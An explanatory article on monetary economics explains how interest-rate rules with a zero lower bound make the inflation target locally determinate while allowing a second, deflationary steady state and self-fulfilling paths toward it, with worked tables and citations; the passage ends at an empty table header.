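# Local determinacy and global multiplicity of self-fulfilling equilibrium paths

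## Self-consistent forecasts, interest-rate rules and what "determinate" means

In macroeconomics, an equilibrium is a situation in which people's plans fit together and their forecasts turn out right. Many models have more than one equilibrium. People's expectations about prices affect the prices they set, so two different expectations can each prove correct. Economists usually call an equilibrium determinate when it is the only one that stays close to a given point, even if the model has others that don't.

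The best-studied case is a central bank that sets its interest rate by a formula. If the bank reacts strongly to inflation, the only equilibrium near its inflation target is the target itself. The same formula can permit other equilibria further away, because interest rates cannot fall far below zero.

### Forecasts that bring about their own outcome

In December 1973 Harold Froehlich, a Wisconsin congressman, warned of a potential toilet paper shortage in the United States. Writers for the late-night television host Johnny Carson dropped the word "potential", and Carson told almost 20 million viewers that there was a shortage. Shoppers then emptied the shelves, according to CBS News' *Remembering the great toilet paper shortage of 1973*, and within weeks the Scott Paper Company was rationing deliveries, blaming panic buying and unfounded rumours. The same thing happened in 2020. Roytburg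 (2026), in *The great toilet paper panic is back as Japan starts stockpiling*, reports that sales on 12 March 2020 were 734% higher than on the same day a year earlier, although researchers later found that production and distribution had been steady throughout.

A published forecast $x$ might be the share of shops that will run out this month. The response function $F$ then gives the share $F(x)$ that do run out once shoppers have read the forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if $x = F(x)$, meaning it comes true after people have reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this set-up to work from 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon, who showed that a continuous response function on a bounded range has at least one self-consistent forecast.

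There may be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose a forecast that 2% of shops will run out leaves shoppers calm, and 2% run out, while a forecast of 70% sends everyone to the shops, and 70% run out. Both forecasts come true, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the harmless one.

Other response functions allow only one self-consistent forecast. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) analyzes a market in which producers must commit to a quantity before they know the price, as farmers do when they plant. If prices and quantities are measured as deviations from their normal levels, producers who expect a price $p^e$ supply $\gamma p^e$, and buyers cut their purchases by $\beta$ for each unit that the actual price rises. Ignoring weather shocks, the market clears at $p = -(\gamma/\beta)\,p^e$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma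 = 1$, a forecast of 10 above normal raises supply enough to push the price 5 below normal. Because this response function slopes downward, it meets the line "outcome equals forecast" only once, at the normal price.

Muth hypothesized that firms' expectations agree on average with the prediction of the relevant economic theory. This is rational expectations, which in the terms used here requires that the forecast people already hold be self-consistent. The forecast does not have to be published, and Muth concluded that a public prediction would have little effect unless it rested on inside information, because firms were already acting on the same forecast. In a model without randomness, the condition becomes perfect foresight, meaning that the forecast is always exactly right.

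Expected inflation is a forecast of this sort, and it resembles the shortage more than the crop. Workers who expect prices to rise ask for higher pay, and firms that expect higher costs plan to charge more. Davidson (2026) collects the evidence in *Inflation Expectations Matter a Lot. But Why?*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. One study found that American consumers who expected inflation to keep rising after the pandemic were more likely to look for a better-paid job. But the direction of cause is hard to establish. Patrick Higgins, an economist at the bank, points out that in the 1970s and 1980s expectations sometimes rose only after inflation had. The simplest models leave out wages and bring in expectations through the bond market.

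### The Fisher equation and the interest-rate rule

A lender cares about what the repaid money will buy. If lenders require a real return of 2% a year and expect prices to rise by 3%, they will ask for about 5%. The Fisher equation states this in general: the nominal interest rate equals the real interest rate plus expected inflation,

$$i_t = r + E_t\,\pi_{t+1},$$

where $E_t\,\pi_{t+1}$ is the forecast that people make today of next period's inflation. The simplest models hold the real rate $r$ constant.

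An interest-rate rule is a formula by which a central bank sets $i_t$ from current inflation, and sometimes from output. The best known is the one John Taylor proposed in 1993 to describe American policy. As stated in *The Taylor Rule and Optimal Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 2001), the rule sets $i_t$ at 4% when inflation is 2% and output is at its potential. It adds 1.5 percentage points for each point of inflation above 2%, and half a point for each percent by which output exceeds potential.

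The coefficient of 1.5 matters because it is larger than one. The Taylor principle is the requirement that the interest rate move more than one-for-one with inflation. A rule that meets it is active, and a rule that falls short is passive, labels that go back to Leeper (1991), in *Equilibria under 'active' and 'passive' monetary and fiscal policies*. When the rule also responds to output, the requirement is a little looser. In Woodford's model, where prices adjust slowly, it reads

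$$\phi_\pi + \frac{1-\beta}{\kappa}\,\phi_y > 1.$$

Here $\phi_\pi$ and $\phi_y$ are the rule's coefficients on inflation and output, $\beta$ is now the household's discount factor, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly output pushes up inflation. The extra term appears because permanently higher inflation in that model brings permanently higher output, and the bank responds to output too. Taylor's coefficients satisfy the condition whatever $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are.

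No central bank can follow such a formula when it prescribes a rate much below zero, because people would hold cash, which pays nothing, rather than lend at that rate. The lowest nominal rate the central bank can set, which is at or near zero, is called the zero lower bound or effective lower bound.

Under passive, or Ricardian, fiscal policy, the government adjusts taxes to cover its debt whatever path prices take. Its budget then rules out no inflation path, so the interest-rate rule alone must determine which path occurs.

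### The linear case, without a floor

Drop output from the rule, ignore the floor for now, and let $\pi^*$ be the inflation target. The rule becomes

$$i_t = r + \pi^* + \phi\,(\pi_t - \pi^*).$$

The Fisher equation and the rule both give the interest rate, so their right-hand sides must be equal. Cancelling $r$ leaves

$$E_t\,\pi_{t+1} - \pi^* = \phi\,(\pi_t - \pi^*).$$

With perfect foresight, the forecast equals the outcome, so the deviation of inflation from target, $d_t$, follows $d_{t+1} = \phi\, d_t$. Cochrane (2011) uses this model in section II of *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, but adds a random disturbance to the rule.

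An equilibrium path is a sequence of outcomes in which everyone's forecasts are correct given everyone's behaviour. Here, any sequence that obeys the equation is an equilibrium path. Past outcomes don't fix today's inflation, so there is a path for every starting value. The table shows a few of them for a 2% target, with inflation in percent.

| Period | $\phi=1.5$, start at 3 | $\phi=1.5$, start at 2 | $\phi=1.5$, start at 1 | $\phi=0.5$, start at 3 | $\phi=0.5$, start at 1 |
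|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.00 | −0.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 5.38 | 2.00 | −1.38 | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 7.06 | 2.00 | −3.06 | 2.06 | 1.94 |

Under the active rule, every path but one moves away from the target. Even a path that starts one hundredth of a point away is more than a full point away after twelve periods. Under the passive rule, every path moves back toward the target, so infinitely many paths stay close to it forever.

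The result for the active rule follows from rewriting the equation as $d_t = d_{t+1}/\phi$, which says that today's deviation is next period's divided by 1.5. Repeating the step $T$ times gives $d_0 = d_T/\phi^T$. If inflation always stays within some distance $B$ of target, then $|d_0|$ is at most $B/\phi^T$. Since this holds for every $T$, $d_0$ must be zero, and the only path that stays within the band is the target itself. A steady state is an equilibrium path on which inflation is constant, and the target steady state is the one at $\pi^*$. A steady state is locally determinate when no other equilibrium path stays close to it forever, so the target steady state is locally determinate under the active rule.

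Allowing for randomness changes little. Correct forecasts have to be right only on average, so next period's inflation can differ from $\phi$ times today's by any surprise that averages zero. The surprise can be a sunspot, a random signal unrelated to fundamentals that matters only because people coordinate their expectations on it. If $\phi$ is below one, the effect of each sunspot fades, and inflation can keep fluctuating around the target even if fundamentals don't change. If $\phi$ is above one, a single sunspot puts inflation on a path that people expect to move ever further from the target.

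The real interest rate never moves in this model, so a higher nominal rate can hold only if people expect higher inflation next period. The active rule therefore makes deviations from the target grow, and the target is unique because every alternative path moves ever further from it. Cochrane stresses that this logic differs from central banks' usual explanation of the Taylor principle, in which the bank raises the interest rate by more than inflation has risen, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, demand weakens and inflation comes back down. Nobody can check the crucial coefficient by watching an economy on its selected path, because determinacy depends on responses off the equilibrium path, which never appear in the data, as Vansteenberghe (2026) points out in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*.

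The proof also does not show how people would come to hold the right forecast. An equilibrium is learnable if forecasters converge to it as they revise their forecasting rule in response to past errors. The usual formal test for this is E-stability (expectational stability). In the slow-price model, determinacy and learnability happen to depend on the same inequality, according to work by James Bullard and Kaushik Mitra that Woodford cites.

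### Three claims of uniqueness

The proof used the band $B$, which does not follow from the Fisher equation or the rule. A path that leaves the band still satisfies every equation in the model, which is why Cochrane, for one, objects to discarding it. In the linear model all the discarded paths explode, but they need not do so in an economy with a floor under interest rates. On the path in the table that starts at 1%, the rule gives an interest rate of about −1.06% by period 3, which the bank cannot set. From there on the linear equation no longer describes the economy, so it cannot show that inflation keeps falling. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1999), in *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, therefore limit the local result to paths on which inflation remains for ever in a small neighbourhood of the target. Among those paths, the target is the only perfect-foresight equilibrium.

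"The equilibrium is unique" can mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

*One steady state near a point* means that no other constant inflation rate near that point satisfies the equations. *One steady state overall* means that no other constant rate satisfies them at all. *One path over time* means that only one sequence of outcomes starting today is an equilibrium, whether or not inflation is constant along it.

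The passive rule in the table shows that the number of steady states does not determine the number of equilibrium paths. With $\phi = 0.5$, a constant deviation must satisfy $d = 0.5\,d$, so $d$ is zero and the target is the only steady state. Yet an equilibrium path begins at every starting value.

Local determinacy means that only one equilibrium path stays close to a given steady state for ever. It therefore rules out a second steady state nearby, since an economy resting there would also stay close for ever. There can still be steady states further away, and once the interest rate has a floor there generally is one, called the unintended steady state, with low or negative inflation and an interest rate at or near zero. Global multiplicity means that there is more than one equilibrium path when paths that leave the neighbourhood are included.

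Even when everyone expects the economy to return to the same steady state, more than one path can lead there. Holden (2022) studies models that are linear except for a constraint such as the zero lower bound, and counts only the paths that return to a given steady state. Standard New Keynesian models, the sticky-price models that many central banks use, still have several such paths, because the economy can spend time at the bound merely because people expect it to, and then recover. Holden finds that targeting the price level instead of the inflation rate restores a single path.

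Piergallini (2026), in *Fiscal Dominance and Global Determinacy*, finds a similar gap under a different policy, in which the interest-rate rule is passive and the government raises its budget surplus only slightly as its debt grows. The standard local test gives one equilibrium, but there are many paths on which inflation converges to the target and households have no reason to change their plans. The local test excludes these paths because government debt moves away from its steady-state level even as inflation settles down.

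Some equilibrium paths neither explode nor converge to the inflation target. Earlier work had recommended active rules that respond to past inflation as a safeguard against self-fulfilling fluctuations. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2003) studied these rules in *Backward-Looking Interest-Rate Rules, Interest-Rate Smoothing, and Macroeconomic Instability* and found that, for plausible parameter values, they allow equilibrium cycles in which inflation circles the target indefinitely. Checking only for paths that converge to the target misses these cycles, even when it correctly shows that exactly one path converges.

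## How the zero lower bound creates a second steady state

In a steady state inflation never changes, so the correct forecast of next period's inflation is today's inflation, $\pi$. The Fisher equation then becomes $i = r + \pi$, a straight line with a slope of one. If $R(\pi)$ is the interest rate that the central bank's rule prescribes at inflation $\pi$, the economy can rest only where

$$R(\pi) = r + \pi.$$

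Each steady state is a point where the rule meets this Fisher line. A linear active rule meets it once, at the target. In *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, Benhabib and colleagues showed that adding a floor to the rule normally makes it meet the line a second time.

Central banks do reach the zero lower bound in practice. In the pandemic recession, the standard Taylor rule prescribed rates far below zero, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss interest rate remains at 0%* (2026) reports that the Swiss National Bank kept its key rate at zero in September 2026.

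### The crossing argument

The rule and the line meet at the inflation target, where the rule is steeper because it is active. Just below the target, the rule therefore sets an interest rate below the line. As inflation falls further, the line falls too, reaching zero when inflation is $-r$. The rule cannot go below zero, so at that point it must be on or above the line. The two must therefore meet again at some inflation rate below the target and no lower than $-r$.

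Let $g(\pi) = R(\pi) - (r + \pi)$ be the gap between the rule and the line. The gap is negative just below $\pi^*$, while $g(-r) = R(-r) \ge 0$. If $R$ is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that the gap is zero at some inflation rate $\pi_L$, with $-r \le \pi_L < \pi^*$. As inflation rises through $\pi_L$, the rule passes from above the line to below it. Unless the two curves are tangent there, the rule's slope at $\pi_L$ is less than one, so policy is passive at this second steady state.

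The rule need not be continuous. Benhabib and colleagues require only that it never prescribes a negative rate, never lowers the rate when inflation rises, and is active at one of the points where it meets the line. Such a rule can jump, but only downward as inflation falls. Below the target the rule is already under the line, and a downward jump takes it further under. The gap can close only as the line comes down, which it does continuously, so the two must meet.

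The argument depends little on the rest of the model, because the steady-state Fisher equation holds whether prices are flexible or sticky, and for a wide range of reasons for holding money. But the argument does assume that the real interest rate is the same in every steady state. This is true in textbook models because a fixed parameter, the household's discount factor, determines the long-run real rate. If the real rate were higher at lower inflation, the Fisher line would be flatter and might not cross the interest-rate rule a second time. *Understanding Persistent Stagnation* (2019) drops the textbook restriction, and in its model the existence of the second steady state depends on further assumptions.

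### A worked example

Take a real rate of 2%, an inflation target of 2% and a coefficient of 1.5. These are the numbers that Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, used for his representative rule, here without its output term. With a floor at zero and everything in percent, the rule is

$$i = \max\{0,\; 4 + 1.5(\pi - 2)\} = \max\{0,\; 1 + 1.5\pi\}.$$

| Inflation | Rate the rule sets | Fisher line, $2+\pi$ | Position of the rule |
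|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.50 | 5.00 | above |
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | on the line |
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | below |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | below |
| −0.67 | 0.00 | 1.33 | below |
| −1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | below |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | on the line |
| −3 | 0.00 | −1.00 | above |

The rule has a kink at inflation of about −0.67%, where the interest rate it sets reaches zero. Below that inflation rate the rule is flat, and the Fisher line meets it at −2%.

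At that second steady state, prices fall by 2% a year and everyone expects them to keep falling at that rate. Money lent at zero interest buys 2% more when it is repaid a year later, so lenders earn the real return they require. Without its floor, the formula would give a rate of −2%, which the bank cannot set, so it leaves the rate at zero. Permanent inflation of 2% and permanent deflation of 2% are both self-consistent forecasts under the same rule.

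The second steady state need not involve deflation, or even a zero interest rate. Benhabib and colleagues also work with a smooth rule that flattens as inflation falls and never reaches zero. They set its parameters to match American averages from 1960 to 1998, with a real rate of 1.8% and an inflation target of 4.2%, and keep the coefficient at 1.5. The second steady state then has inflation of 0.7%, so the Fisher equation gives an interest rate of 2.5%. The slope of the rule there is 0.63, so policy is passive although the central bank could still cut the interest rate.

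### Why a stronger response does not help

Since local determinacy depends on the coefficient being larger than one, a central bank might hope to remove the second steady state by making it larger still. In the kinked rule, the coefficient affects only where the rule reaches zero. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2009), in *Liquidity traps with global Taylor Rules*, give the formula for that point, which in the notation used here is

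$$\pi_{\text{kink}} = \pi^* - \frac{r + \pi^*}{\phi}.$$

The kink is at −0.67% inflation when the coefficient $\phi$ is 1.5, at 0% when it is 2, at 1% when it is 4 and at 1.6% when it is 10. The second steady state stays at −2% in every case, because the Fisher equation on the flat part of the rule is $0 = r + \pi$, which does not contain $\phi$. A more aggressive central bank satisfies the local condition by a wider margin, but its policy rate also reaches zero at a higher inflation rate.

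Raising the inflation target doesn't remove the second steady state either, for the same reason. *Exiting a Liquidity Trap and The Neo Fisher Effect* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2020) makes this point against the common proposal to raise the target. If the bank in the example aims for 4% instead of 2%, the kink moves up to 0%, but the second steady state stays at −2%.

Under the smooth rule, raising the coefficient from 1.5 to 2 in the American calibration lowers the second steady state from 0.7% to about −0.6%. Larger coefficients lower it further, towards −1.8%, but never remove it.

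The second steady state remains even if the rule takes past shortfalls in rate cuts into account. The Federal Reserve publishes such a rule with a floor of 0.125%, an "adjusted" Taylor rule that David Reifschneider and John Williams studied in 2000. After a spell at the floor, it keeps the rate low for longer to make up for the cuts that the bank could not deliver. With the numbers of the example, and unemployment at its long-run level, inflation in the second steady state is −1.875%. The shortfall grows every period in that state, so the rate stays at the floor.

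### Rules that raise the rate as inflation falls

One kind of active rule can avoid a second steady state. If the central bank abruptly raises its interest rate when inflation falls below some level, the rule can jump from below the Fisher line to above it without intersecting it. Benhabib and colleagues draw such a rule but set it aside because they find it "implausible" that a central bank would make a discrete increase in its rate while inflation was declining.

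In *Seven Faces of "The Peril"* (2010), Bullard, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, modifies a policy rule to remove the second steady state. He starts with a smooth rule and a real rate of 0.5%, which give steady states at inflation of 2.3% and −0.5%. In the modified rule, the central bank sets its rate at 1.5% whenever inflation is below 0.5%. The Fisher line is at 1% or lower in that region, so the second crossing disappears. But just above the threshold, the original rule gives a rate of only about 0.02%, so the bank would have to raise its rate by almost 1.5 percentage points when inflation fell below 0.5%. Bullard grants that few would advocate this.

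Removing the crossing may also not be enough to bring inflation back to target. Two reviewers of Bullard's article, Costas Azariadis and Jess Benhabib, warned that the economy could oscillate around the jump, which would act as a "pseudo steady state". Bullard knew of no research on this question in this setting.

Two of the three economists who had set the exception aside, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, later proposed something close to it. Under the proposal in *Liquidity Traps* (2010), the central bank drops the Taylor rule once inflation falls below a threshold and follows a preset path for the interest rate instead. In their simulation, the threshold is −0.25%. The bank holds its rate at 0.25% for eight quarters, then raises it by 0.25 percentage points each quarter until it reaches 2.8%. Inflation returns to its 2.3% target after about five years. They argue that such a gradual path could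 look like easing, and that the harder task would be to persuade the public that the bank was raising rates to raise inflation. The proposal does not stop inflation from falling to the threshold.

The case for ignoring such rules therefore depends on a judgement about what central banks would be willing to do, and two of the people who made that judgement have since recommended a policy that is hard to reconcile with it. The crossing argument still holds for rules that never raise the rate as inflation falls.

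### Floors above and below zero

The argument works for any floor below the rate that goes with the target, not only zero. If the lowest rate the bank can set is $f$, the kinked rule has its second steady state at $\pi = f - r$. With a floor of −0.75% in the example, the rule becomes flat at inflation of about −1.17% and meets the line at −2.75%. A slightly negative floor gives the bank more room to cut, but the second steady state remains, with faster deflation.

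A higher floor on the interest rate raises inflation in the second steady state. Bullard notes that the Bank of England kept its rate at or above 2% for 314 years. With a real rate of 0.5%, that floor would put the second steady state at 1.5% inflation, close enough to target that policymakers might hardly mind which steady state the economy reached. But a higher floor also leaves less room to cut rates in a recession.

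If a central bank could credibly promise to follow its formula to any negative rate, the second crossing would disappear. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe found in their 2009 article that self-fulfilling slides into low inflation can still occur in this case, depending on how money enters people's preferences. In the worked example, inflation on such a path would approach −0.67%, the level at which the formula sets a zero interest rate, even though that is not a steady state. So the absence of a second steady state does not by itself rule out paths that end in a liquidity trap, where interest rates are at or near zero and cuts can no longer revive inflation.

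### What the crossing leaves open

The existence of a second steady state does not show that an economy could reach it from the target. Benhabib and colleagues say it would be "naive" to call active rules destabilizing just because a second steady state exists. Inflation in the major industrial countries has moved smoothly, which is hard to reconcile with an economy that jumps between steady states over the business cycle. Benhabib and colleagues also doubt that policymakers switch between active and passive policy that often.

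A second crossing does not by itself guarantee a second steady state, because a steady state may have to satisfy other equations in the model. In Benhabib and colleagues' sticky-price model, for example, output must also be constant, at a level consistent with the prices firms choose. They check that such a level exists at the second crossing under their main assumptions.

With perfect foresight, the economy in the example cannot jump directly from one steady state to the other. Suppose inflation is 2% today and everyone foresees −2% next period. The Fisher equation then requires an interest rate of 0%, but the rule sets 4%, so this is not an equilibrium, and an economy exactly at the target has to stay there. To reach −2%, it would have to begin slightly below the target and pass through the inflation rates in between, with every forecast correct. The crossing argument covers only constant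 inflation rates, so it cannot show whether such a path exists.

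## Self-fulfilling paths that start near the target

In the worked example, the economy can rest at 2% inflation or at −2%, but with perfect foresight it cannot jump from one to the other. It can still get there in smaller steps. Combining the Fisher equation with the kinked rule gives next period's inflation as a function of today's:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \max\{-2,\; 2 + 1.5(\pi_t - 2)\}.$$

The first term is the Fisher equation at an interest rate of zero, and the second is the linear equation for the active rule. *Macroeconomic Dynamics Near the ZLB* (Aruoba and Schorfheide, 2013) uses the same two equations, with growth factors in place of percentages, to introduce a larger model of the American economy.

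### From 1.9% to −2%

Suppose inflation starts at 1.9%, a tenth of a point below target. All figures in the table are in percent.

| Period | Inflation | Rate the rule sets | Forecast of next period's inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 3.85 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 3.78 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 3.66 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 3.49 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 3.24 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 2.86 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 2.29 | 0.29 |
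| 7 | 0.29 | 1.44 | −0.56 |
| 8 | −0.56 | 0.16 | −1.84 |
| 9 | −1.84 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 10 | −2.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

Each forecast matches the inflation rate in the row below it. In period 0, inflation is 1.9%, so the bank sets a rate of 3.85%. Lenders then earn a 2% real return only if prices rise by 1.85%, so they must expect that, and it happens. The next interest rate is 3.78%, so people forecast 1.78%, which also comes true. In period 9 the formula gives −1.77%, so the bank sets the rate at zero, people forecast −2%, and nothing changes after that.

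Causation runs in the other direction, from expected future inflation to inflation today. If everyone expects 1.85% inflation next period, lenders ask for 3.85%. The rule gives that rate only if inflation today is 1.9%, so today's prices must adjust to produce that inflation rate. The forecast of 1.85% is correct only if people next period expect 1.78%, and so on down the table. Inflation would fall without limit if there were no floor, but the floor ends this chain of forecasts at −2%. That forecast is self-consistent, since inflation stays at −2% if everyone expects it to.

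This economy is otherwise identical to one that stays at 2%. Both have the same real interest rate, rule and target, and neither has had a shock.

The target is still locally determinate because this path, like every other that starts off target, leaves any narrow band around 2%. But it never moves more than four percentage points from the target. The local proof derived the initial deviation by dividing a future deviation by 1.5 for each period in between. Here, that step is valid only until the interest rate reaches zero, so the proof no longer shows that the initial deviation must be zero.

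If inflation starts anywhere below 2%, it converges to −2%. If it starts above 2%, it rises without limit, because the rule sets a minimum interest rate but no maximum. Economists disagree about whether to count either group of paths as equilibria.

### A closer start only delays the arrival

Any deviation from the target grows by half each period, however small it is, so an economy that starts closer to the target only takes longer to get far from it.

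| Starting distance below target (points) | First period at −2% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 21 |
| 0.000001 | 38 |

Inflation reaches −2% one period after it falls more than about 2.67 points below target, the point at which the rule hits its floor. Starting ten times closer to the target delays its arrival by five or six periods, and only a path that starts exactly at the target never reaches −2%.

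The paths are also closely related. An economy that starts at 1.933% has inflation of 1.9% one period later and then follows the table. The *Appendix to “Macroeconomic Dynamics Near the ZLB”* (2013) gives a formula for the whole slide. Without the random shocks, the logarithm of the ratio of inflation to target, both measured as growth factors, is $-\phi^{\,t-t_0}$ until the economy reaches the floor. Changing $t_0$ moves the same slide earlier or later. An observer who sees inflation at target to within measurement error therefore cannot tell whether the slide has already begun.

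### Flexible prices in continuous time

*The Perils of Taylor Rules* shows that the same thing happens in models where households choose how much to consume and how much money to hold. In its simplest model, each household receives a fixed amount of goods, prices are flexible, and time is continuous. Let $\lambda$ be the value to a household of one more unit of goods today. A household that saves optimally has

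$$\dot\lambda = \lambda\,[\,r + \pi - R(\pi)\,],$$

where the dot denotes a rate of change over time and $r$ is now the rate at which households discount the future. If the real interest rate $R - \pi$ is below $r$, households would rather consume now than later. They are content to wait only if goods are becoming more valuable to them, so $\lambda$ must be rising.

Since consumption is fixed, $\lambda$ can rise only if something else makes goods more valuable. In this model that is money. Benhabib and colleagues assume that holding more money raises the value of an extra unit of consumption, and people hold more money when the interest rate is lower. This gives a decreasing function $\lambda = L(R)$, and substituting it into the equation above gives

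$$\dot\pi = \frac{-L(R(\pi))}{L'(R(\pi))\,R'(\pi)}\,[\,R(\pi) - \pi - r\,].$$

The fraction is always positive, because $L'$ is negative and the other terms are positive. Whether inflation rises or falls therefore depends only on whether the rule lies above or below the Fisher line. Inflation rises just above the target, where the rule lies above the line, and falls between the two steady states, where the rule lies below it. Any path that starts between the steady states therefore converges to the unintended one, however close to the target it starts.

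This result depends on the link between money and consumption. If the value of consumption doesn't depend on money holdings, $\lambda$ is constant in this model, so $R(\pi) = r + \pi$ must hold at every instant and inflation cannot move gradually from one steady state to the other. The discrete recursion does not need this link, because the bank reacts to inflation over the period just ended, while lenders care about inflation over the period to come. In continuous time these two rates are the same.

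### When prices are slow to change

Most models for policy analysis assume that prices adjust slowly. In the sticky-price model of *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, changing a price at any rate other than the target inflation rate is costly, and output can vary. The equation for $\lambda$ is unchanged, but a second one describes how firms set prices:

$$\dot\pi = r(\pi - \pi^*) - \frac{y\lambda}{\theta}\,\bigl[\,1 + \eta(1 - s)\,\bigr].$$

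Here $y$ is output, $\theta$ measures the cost of changing prices, $\eta$ is the price elasticity of demand, which is below −1, and $s$ is the cost of producing one more unit, measured in goods. The bracket is zero when firms earn the markup they want. If $s$ is above the level that gives them this markup, firms raise prices now instead of waiting, which makes inflation high today relative to later.

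An equilibrium path is now a path for the pair $(\lambda, \pi)$, and neither variable has a starting value inherited from the past. Under an active rule, the target is a source in the standard case, so every nearby path moves away from it. The unintended steady state is a saddle, so nearby paths lead into it only if they lie on one particular curve. In the flexible-price model, any initial inflation rate between the steady states belongs to an equilibrium path, but here initial inflation and initial output must together place the economy on that curve.

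Proposition 1 of the paper concerns where that curve comes from. It assumes that money and consumption enter household preferences separately, so that neither affects the value of the other, and that households are not too willing to shift consumption over time. If the real interest rate is positive but small, and the rule's coefficient is only slightly above one, then paths that start near the target converge either to the unintended steady state, along the curve that joins it to the target, or to a cycle around the target. In the second case, every starting point in an area around the target leads to the cycle.

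The proof uses a theorem by Nancy Kopell and Louis Howard. The two steady states merge if the real rate is zero and the coefficient is one, and the theorem describes what can happen when both parameters move slightly away from this case. The steady states are then still close together, so the proposition doesn't cover a coefficient of 1.5 or a real rate of 2%. Benhabib and colleagues rely on simulations for those values.

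Piergallini proves the connection without this restriction, for a model with no cycles. The proof uses a small circle of points around the target and the path that starts from each point. Each point either lies on the curve that leads into the unintended steady state or eventually moves into a region where inflation is below the unintended rate. If every point moved into that region, the whole circle would end up there. The circle stretches as its points move, but it must still surround the target because no path can pass through a steady state. A loop entirely below the unintended inflation rate cannot surround a target above it, so at least one point must lie on the curve. The circle can be as small as one likes, so there are such starting points arbitrarily close to the target.

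The kind of path also depends on how firms set prices. In Guillermo Calvo's 1983 sticky-price model, the change in inflation depends only on demand. Benhabib and colleagues note that an active rule then produces infinitely many nested cycles around the target. The smallest cycles stay close to the target forever, so the target isn't even locally determinate in that model.

### The American calibration

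The simulations use the smooth rule with the American calibration, which has a coefficient of 1.5, a target of 4.2% and an unintended steady state at 0.7%. Benhabib and colleagues set the markup at 5% and assume that the money stock changes hands three times a year. With these numbers, the target is the only equilibrium in its neighbourhood, but a path still runs from it to the unintended steady state.

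Inflation on this path swings above and below the target for a long time, reaching a high of 5.7% and a low of 0.7%, before it falls for good. Benhabib and colleagues regard fluctuations of that size as realistic.

The path remains when one number is changed at a time, whether the coefficient is set to 2, the target to 3%, the real rate to 4% or the markup to 20%. It also remains when price changes are a tenth as costly, though the economy then moves along it much faster. It remains even when money changes hands twenty times a year, so the result doesn't require people to hold large amounts of cash.

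The path survives similar changes if having more money makes consumption more valuable. If it makes consumption less valuable, some changes do remove the path, but nearby paths then usually converge to the target, so the target is no longer locally determinate and there are more equilibria near it.

These models leave out capital, such as machines and buildings, which is central to other models of the economy. Hornstein, Hursey and Wolman (2014), in *Monetary Policy and Global Equilibria in an Economy with Capital*, add it to a discrete-time model with sticky prices. They look for paths by starting near the unintended steady state and running the equations backwards. With an inflation target of about 2% a year, they find paths that begin with exactly the capital stock of the target steady state and end in the unintended one. One of these paths also begins with inflation exactly on target.

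Without capital, the path into the unintended steady state starts at the target, but when capital is added, many paths lead there and only one of them starts at the target. On that path, inflation oscillates with swings that widen and later die down. The search for these paths is numerical, and Hornstein and colleagues presume that there is a continuum of such paths but haven't proved it.

Inflation can begin on target and then fall. Suppose people expect their consumption to rise. They save enough for that only if the real interest rate is higher than usual. When inflation is on target, the nominal rate is at its usual level, so the real rate is higher only if people expect inflation to fall below target. When inflation does fall, the active rule cuts the nominal rate by more than the fall in inflation. This lowers the real rate, so either consumption growth or inflation must fall further.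 The effect weakens near the unintended steady state, where the rule is passive.

The timing of the rule matters more when the model includes capital. If the bank then responds to next period's inflation instead of today's, many paths stay close to the target, and many stay close to the unintended steady state. The dynamics are much the same under either timing in the model without capital, which Hursey and Wolman (2010) studied in *Monetary Policy and Global Equilibria in a Production Economy*.

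### What an econometrician would see

An economist who estimated the central bank's rule from data on the path calibrated to the United States could easily conclude that all was well. The rule is active when inflation is above 2.6%. Inflation mostly stays above that rate while it swings around 4.2%, so the estimated coefficient would be above one, and inflation would appear to fluctuate steadily around its target. Benhabib and colleagues point out that the economy could meanwhile be heading into a liquidity trap.

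A linear approximation to their model near the target shows how hard the difference would be to detect. With their parameter values, each swing lasts a little over six years and is about 6% larger than the one before. Forty years of data would contain about six swings, which would grow by only about 40% in total. Ordinary shocks in a real economy would easily hide such a trend. The approximation is good only near the target, and the swings stop following this pattern as they grow.

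So a long record of stable inflation under an active rule is only weak evidence that the economy is on the path that stays at the target, and it isn't evidence for the other path either. Benhabib and colleagues conclude that a central bank with an active rule is more likely to lead its economy into a deflationary spiral than one that fixes its interest rate or exchange rate. Their results show that such spirals can be equilibria, but the models don't include a probability for them. For a spiral to occur, everyone would also have to hold the particular forecasts that go with it.

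### Rules that respond to past inflation

In practice, central banks respond to average inflation over some earlier period. Looking back seems helpful because people's expectations cannot change past inflation. Benhabib and colleagues, in their 2003 article on backward-looking rules, let the bank respond to a weighted average of all past inflation, with the greatest weight on the most recent. They also assume that firms need money to produce, so a higher interest rate raises costs.

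If the average lag is long enough, exactly one path returns to the target for any given history of inflation. An economy that starts slightly off that path can be drawn into one of the cycles mentioned earlier. Unlike the slide in the sticky-price model, these cycles don't require output and inflation to match each other exactly at the start, because they attract every path in a region around them. The table gives three of the article's examples, all with a coefficient of 1.5 and a target of 4.2%.

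| Model | Average lag | Inflation over the cycle | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
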